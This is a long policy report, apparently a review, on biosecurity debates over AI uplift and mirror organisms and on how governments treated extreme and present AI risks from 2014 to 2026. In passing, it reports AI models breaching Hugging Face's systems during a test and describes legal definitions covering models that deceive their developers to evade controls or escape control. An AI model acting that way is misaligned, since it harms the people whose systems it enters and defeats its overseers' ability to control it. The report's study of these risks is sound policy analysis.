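| Do-it-yourself biologists could give terrorists knowledge and equipment | Most amateurs do simple projects with basic equipment |
| Cheap DNA makes pathogens easy to obtain | Buying DNA is only the start of a long and difficult process |
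| Non-experts could design radically new pathogens | Experts cannot reliably predict how a redesigned pathogen will behave |
| Terrorists want biological weapons that kill on a huge scale | Few have tried, and most prefer weapons they already know how to use |

Their argument rests on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A cook can follow a meringue recipe exactly and still fail because they have never seen the right texture. Laboratory work requires many such judgements, and a team also needs managers, steady funding and colleagues who can spot mistakes.

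Considerable historical evidence supports them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, spent years trying to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. It turned to nerve gas instead. The Soviet biological weapons programme needed tens of thousands of employees. The anthrax letters are further evidence if they came from an Army specialist with decades of experience.

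But failed attempts from the 1990s show what skills people needed then. Defenders of current policy reply that software and robots can now supply some of that skill. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND argued in 2025 that specialists had exaggerated the skill barrier, since an AI system can put into words much of what a novice would once have learned from a supervisor.

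Written tests support Brent and McKelvey. In April 2025 researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and their colleagues published a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, with questions meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. In a study published in February 2026, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on written biology tasks as those without.

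Results in the laboratory have been much less dramatic. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices basic laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of work with viruses. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

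This trial largely supports Jefferson and her colleagues, since ready answers did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. It also tested beginners, while people who already have some training may benefit most.

Robots raise a different problem for the critique, because they don't need hands-on skill. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a model had designed tens of thousands of protein-making experiments for an automated laboratory, cutting costs by 40%. A terrorist would need to own such a laboratory or rent time in one. Owners who rent out time could check customers as DNA suppliers do, so automation also creates an opportunity for control.

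Fear of AI has already affected policy. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut. The 2014 critique is compatible with this work. If skill is the main barrier, the people to worry about are trained ones, and DNA screening applies to them too. But the critique suggests that governments should also pay attention to who is acquiring skills and organising teams, because DNA orders won't show this.

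### Mirror life

In December 2024 scientists asked for a halt to efforts to create *mirror organisms*, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of "left-handed" amino acids, while DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Chemists can make some individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

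Thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, might cause a catastrophe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice one whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other natural enemies that keep bacteria in check might also miss it. The group thought such an organism was at least a decade away, and published a technical report of about 300 pages on how it had reached its conclusions.

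Several signatories had reasons to hope that mirror organisms would prove safe. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but abandoned the work. Michael Kay of the University of Utah makes mirror molecules for use as medicines. They and their co-authors recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would not be dangerous. They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules.

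Like grey goo, the mirror-cell scenario involves a self-copying thing that does not exist and that nature might be unable to stop. But biologists were already doing funded work towards a mirror cell, and immunologists could examine the proposed mechanism using mirror molecules that chemists had made. The group also stated what would change its mind, which the Royal Society's working group had not done for molecular manufacturing.

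Scientists and officials discussed the warning at a series of international meetings, beginning in Paris in June 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Some scientists think a ban is premature, according to 虎嗅网, which reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law against the research. Part of the disagreement is about how early to stop the research, because some of the molecular machinery a mirror cell would need is also useful for making drugs.

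A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 introduced the first government restriction by adding the "creation of mirror organisms" to the prohibited research. Like the rest of the policy, it applies only to federally funded work, so a privately funded laboratory could still legally try to create them.

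## AI: what governments paid attention to, 2014 to 2026

Government attention to extreme AI scenarios has shifted repeatedly, whereas officials set grey goo aside and never returned to it. Governments did little about extreme AI scenarios until 2023, then took them up quickly. In 2025 several governments turned to economic competition, and in 2026 new AI models and a serious breach renewed attention to the extreme scenarios.

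### Before 2023: warnings from researchers, laws about uses

In 2014 Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that machines much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that nobody could correct. Alfred Nordmann had criticized Bostrom's argument about human-level AI seven years earlier. In 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter asking for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial. In 2017 a group of them met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA, and agreed on 23 principles, including one on planning for catastrophic risks.

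In October 2016, President Obama's advisers concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. They thought the best preparation was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had. The British government wrote in its 2021 *National AI Strategy* that it took this long-term risk seriously, but it made no rules about it.

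Legislators focused on present harms. Since 2018, EU data protection law has limited fully automated decisions about people. Illinois passed a law in 2019 on employers who use AI to analyse video interviews. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by what people used them for. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, marking exams and policing. General-purpose models have no single use, so they fitted the scheme poorly.

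Almost no officials were working on extreme scenarios in these years, so laws about bias and privacy did not displace that work. Obama's advisers came closest to deciding to set extreme scenarios aside. They were counting on absorption, in which work on one risk also covers another. Their reasoning was only partly sound, because an official who learns to audit a hiring tool for bias knows more about auditing AI but still can't tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

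### 2023 and 2024: extreme scenarios reach the agenda

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for six months. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI also asked for licensing of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems.

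Governments responded within months. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that made developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A few days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies began signing voluntary safety commitments, and 20 eventually signed.

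The EU changed its draft AI Act, and the final version has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

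Governments continued to address present harms during this time. The AI Act kept its rules on hiring, policing and other high-risk uses. Biden's order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In the autumn of 2023, the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine forums. Judging by their titles, five were mainly about present harms or the ordinary uses of AI: the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. Only one was called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The other three were an opening session, one on innovation and one on national security. The titles are a rough guide, since a senator could have raised extinction at any of the forums.

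Hearings are also an imperfect measure of what governments paid attention to. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, so the hearings may reflect what companies wanted to discuss as much as what worried the senators.

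By most measures, attention to both kinds of risk was rising. The laws and orders of these two years don't show present harms getting less attention, though some people still argued that talk of catastrophe was a distraction from them.

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

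In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. These signings do not show that concern about present harms displaced concern about the extreme scenario. He could have signed all 18 bills, and nothing in his reasons for the veto suggests that the deepfake laws made him less willing to sign SB 1047.

### 2025: the turn to competition

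President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In February governments met in Paris for the third summit, which the French hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit. Vice President Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Three days after the summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the Trump administration published a national AI Action Plan, which opened with an attack on "red tape and onerous regulation".

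Official attention clearly moved away from extreme scenarios, but it did not shift to present harms. Biden's order had addressed both, and its protections against both ended. British ministers said the renamed institute would focus on serious threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. If anything, that change favoured extreme scenarios, although ministers also included fraud and child abuse material in the institute's remit.

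The same thing happened in Brussels. During the week of the Paris summit, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In November it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. It left the duties for models with systemic risk in force.

Republican US senators tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. It would have blocked rules on both deepfakes and catastrophes, and the Senate rejected it.

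This pattern suggests that catastrophic risks and present harms both lost government attention to a third aim, rather than that one displaced the other. Officials moved towards investment, exports and competition with China, so people worried about either kind of risk had reason to complain.

The American government also narrowed its focus somewhat, telling its renamed centre to work on "demonstrable" risks and giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This kept catastrophic misuse on the agenda but left little room for loss of control, which nobody had demonstrated in 2025. However, the Action Plan recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and watch for unforeseen ones. Both institutes went on testing models, so their new names are a poor measure of what they do.

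### California and New York go the other way

As the federal government paid less attention to catastrophic risks from AI, two states passed the first American laws written specifically for them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier models, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that three state bills from the summer of 2025 had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

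SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists three ways this could happen. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

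The law's main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are about five to eight of them. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally.

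SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. The figures on audits, deadlines and penalties come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown of a model | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | Developer only reports on its use of outside evaluators |
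| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

For a model whose computing cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the law's main duties.

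The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently without injuring anyone. As the definitions read, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to California only if it had caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

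New York's law followed a similar course. The legislature passed a version that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, but Hochul's amendments brought it closer to SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The amended law still requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

These two laws are still strong evidence that extreme scenarios remained on the American agenda in 2025. Legislators reduced the duties but continued to address extreme risks. From January 2027, a California state department must also recommend each year whether the definitions in the state's law need updating.

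### 2026: the extreme scenarios become less speculative

In February 2026 the summit series moved to New Delhi under a new name, the AI Impact Summit. The American delegation promoted exports and spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The final declaration favoured voluntary, industry-led measures, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasted it with the emphasis on safety at Bletchley.

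Two months later Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to a model named Mythos, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House began to consider reviewing the most capable models before their release. President Trump postponed one order on the subject because he disliked its contents, then signed another on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). Under the signed order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the government used export controls, which are mandatory, to bar non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

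The Hugging Face breach followed in July, and two announcements late in the year added to the evidence. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government before the announcement, withheld the methods and saw no immediate threat to the public.

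By December 2026, models had broken into another company's systems during a test, sped up the research that produces their successors, and found flaws in cryptography already in use. These are steps in the catastrophic scenarios that Obama's advisers had treated as remote ten years earlier. They don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but officials can no longer say that every step towards one is hypothetical.

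### How governments responded in 2026

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

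The Accord at first had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. As Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

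Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it.

International statements also became stronger in November. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that it contained no deadlines and that neither the United States nor China had signed. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay which warned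 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay has no legal force, but the party leadership uses the journal to show officials which worries it considers acceptable.

Governments still had economic aims. On 2 September the G20 countries issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opened with productivity, competitiveness and growth.

Meanwhile, American states continued to legislate on present harms. By 1 July they had passed 109 AI laws, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Fourteen covered companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Most of these fourteen require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) reported that California had since added several laws on chatbots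 and digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance.

Protection against discrimination fared worse. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but legislators cut it back sharply in 2026. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of such laws nationally. Employment is a partial exception. The law firm Epstein Becker Green found that states were moving beyond only requiring employers to tell applicants about AI, towards also requiring them to carry out audits and prevent discrimination.

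This is the most plausible case of displacement in the AI record, and it involves two present harms. Discrimination was on the agenda and lost attention while children's safety gained it. The fourth condition is doubtful, though, because federal pressure could explain both changes without either harm displacing the other. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law but said that federal efforts to override state laws should spare rules on child safety.

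### What binds in December 2026

| Measure | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Binding since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
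| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | Binding since May 2025 |
| State laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring | Present harms | Binding in the states that passed them, once in force |
| US government access before release | Cyberattacks and national security | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Safety of frontier models | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Outside testing and alerts about incidents | Voluntary |
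| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | Proposed |
| White House National Policy Framework | A national law that would override state AI laws | Proposed |
| UN framework | Global risks from AI | Requested by the secretary-general |

Illinois went further than California or New York. Under the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large frontier developers will have to pay for an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones elsewhere. The audits begin in 2028, so the Accord's voluntary auditors may be the only ones working for the first year.

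Apart from export controls, the American rules that bind frontier developers on catastrophic risk come almost entirely from three states. The *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* would override state AI laws. If Congress did this without creating equivalent federal duties, most of the binding rules could disappear at once, even though officials were talking about catastrophe more than they had in 2025.

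### What the counts show

Most state AI laws concern present harms. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found that legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144. Of those laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only two with the safety of frontier models. MultiState's total is lower than Brennen's 159 for the same year, presumably because the two define an AI law differently, but any plausible definition would give similar proportions.

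The frontier laws' small share is misleading. Twenty-seven of the 144 laws imposed no duties, and only 28 imposed duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Frontier laws make up 7% of those 28. They also reach nearly all the companies that could build the most dangerous models, while a deepfake law in one state does little about images made in another. The number of frontier laws has risen from none in 2024 to two in 2025 and three in 2026.

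Federal documents have a different emphasis. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 of them, dated from January 2020 to January 2026. For each of 24 risks, they counted how many documents mentioned it and how many of those described specific measures against it in some detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
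|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Unsafe racing between companies or countries | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals of its own | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Toxic content, including child abuse material | 38 | 6% | 17 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

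More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but almost equal numbers contain detailed measures against them (40 and 37). Loss of control has had much less attention, with only ten documents in six years setting out detailed measures against AI that pursues its own goals. Hung and colleagues also list 160 documents under fraud and 112 under cyberattacks and weapons, but their appendix swaps the definitions of those two categories, so the counts may be swapped too.

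The figures combine all six years, so they cannot show a trend or displacement. They also count a failed bill the same as a major executive order. A language model classified the documents, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, an online database of AI risks that includes these ratings, it tended to overstate coverage in documents with general language about governance. That might explain some of the 251 documents counted as covering racing, since American policy papers often mention competition with China and only 41 of the 251 had detailed measures.

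More importantly, the dataset mostly leaves out general statutes, such as those against discrimination and fraud, because it covers documents written about AI. It therefore understates how much law already addresses present harms. Less general law applies to extreme scenarios, particularly loss of control.

Another count, *Most AI governance doesn’t govern*, rated 21 laws, agreements and company policies on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk, from 0 if a document ignored the risk to 3 if it had both precautions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64. These are one analyst's ratings, but they match Hung and colleagues' finding that most documents deal with a risk in a few sentences. The companies' own policies covered frontier risks best. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow those policies and to publish a justification within 30 days if they change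 them materially.

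## Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from present harms, or the reverse?

In 2023, as governments began to take extreme AI scenarios seriously, critics complained that talk of catastrophe was taking attention from the harms AI does today (the *distraction argument*). Some people who worry about catastrophe make the reverse complaint, that concern about present harms leaves too little effort for preventing extinction.

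### The two arguments

The distraction argument has four steps:

1. Talk of extreme scenarios attracts a great deal of attention.
2. People and institutions have a limited amount of attention to give to AI.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they would otherwise have had.
4. This is bad, because those harms are hurting people now and governments could reduce them.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the distraction argument within days of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed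 them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, called the harms of AI "real and present" and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

That June, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema by four AI researchers, argued that institutions, like individuals, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing.

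A House of Lords committee also warned British policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made a milder version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They took long-term risks seriously but thought that speculation about superintelligence was weakening governance.

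*Nature*'s editors also made a more serious charge, that frightening talk serves the companies. In a passage Price quotes, they wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". If so, present harms would lose out even if governments could attend to both problems, because companies would be using talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation.

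The reverse argument is that present harms distract from catastrophic risks. Present harms have identifiable victims and familiar remedies, so they draw limited attention away from work on catastrophe, which matters because extinction is irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI extinction for two decades, has complained that smaller, current issues derailed efforts to prevent it.

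Other people worried about extinction have ranked it above present harms. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes two of them. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute behind the pause letter, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the possibility that AI will replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". These remarks show why critics expect people who think this way to neglect bias, but they don't show that work on bias detracts from work on extinction.

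Price called *Nature*'s dismissal of catastrophe "little short of reckless". But he also wanted governments to keep working on present harms, and compared working on only one kind of risk to tying one hand behind one's back.

### Whether catastrophe attracts attention

The public seems to find extinction less compelling than critics assumed. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

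Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Weapons of mass destruction, also an extreme scenario, did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, so the ranking doesn't divide simply between catastrophe and present harms. People may respond more to dangers they can picture. The mental health result is less reliable because one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average.

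The same paper reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI risk, including catastrophic risk, so the result was both unwelcome and useful to them. They concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to create pressure for laws that would reduce AI risks in general. The experiment did not test whether this approach would lead to such laws. Legislators can satisfy parents worried about chatbots by passing a law about chatbots, as many American states have done, without addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

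In 2023, officials responded within months to warnings about extinction, although no mass movement was behind them. The first step of the distraction argument is therefore much more plausible for governments than for the public.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to suit the results.

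Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's catastrophic risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

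The table gives the average effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading none.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Clear after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
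| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

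Only one of the seven results about present harms suggests that talk of catastrophe distracts from them. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, or about a twentieth of the scale. The effect did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate more statements. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, although the third experiment had no British participants and so could not rule out an effect in Britain.

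Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were comparing extinction with biased hiring. Some may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad. If so, their ratings would not show changes in how seriously they took each risk.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to present harms, which agrees with the COVID-19 research on the finite pool of worry. But they measured effects in a single sitting, and months of coverage might have a different effect. The hypothesis was also only that reading about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, so the results do not show whether reading about bias makes people care less about catastrophe.

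The experiments also measured people's concern, not how legislatures divide their limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

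Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, responded to the experiments by publicly admitting he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, though, because he thought campaigners on the two kinds of risk had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 order, even though they generally did not want to work together.

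### What governments, funders and researchers did

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported. They relied on recent American policy and on indicators that an AI governance researcher compiled in late 2023.

The funding indicators show no sign of a collapse. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. Two organisations are a small sample,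 and foundations may have decided on some grants before the publicity began.

Public interest in present harms had not collapsed either. Prominent critics of present-day AI were gaining Twitter followers faster than before. A statistical model of Google searches linked interest in extinction with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League. It found no clear effect for most other topics. The model adds little evidence because it assumed that no hidden influence affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

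The Bletchley summit came closer to supporting the distraction argument. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme scenarios, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. A two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, so a session on one subject takes the place of a session on another. However, the summit was held because of fear of frontier AI. Without that fear, campaigners against bias would probably have had no summit at all, and so not even one roundtable on fairness.

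Extreme scenarios and present harms both lost attention to economic competition at the 2025 Paris summit. An article in Tech Policy Press welcomed the shift away from extreme scenarios, describing the dangers that the conference had ignored as "far-fetched". But if talk of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention when it faded.

Studies published in 2026 also suggest that enthusiasm for AI draws more attention away from present harms than fear of AI does. Leach found that talk of AI's benefits sidelined current harms at the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. Senators often repeated the industry's hopeful predictions without the caveats witnesses had attached. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports of 18 American state committees on AI and found that the reports discussed benefits in more depth than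 risks.

None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the research literature that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison did. This difference doesn't show that concern about present harms drew attention away from loss of control, because nothing suggests that these committees had ever worked on loss of control.

Legislators elsewhere do talk about at least one present harm. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats. When they discussed regulation, though, their most common subject was protection for copyright, the media and creative workers, at 36.1%. The study covers only debate about work, so it cannot show whether legislators talk more about jobs or about extinction. It does suggest that the present harm they discuss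 most as a threat can differ from the one they discuss most when considering remedies.

The best evidence of a changing balance comes from research conferences. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers by subject, all accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety, which covers misuse, loss of control and similar dangers, rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Papers on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and other harms to people, stayed between 5% and 7% and ended below safety. Silva concludes that safety has overshadowed ethics.

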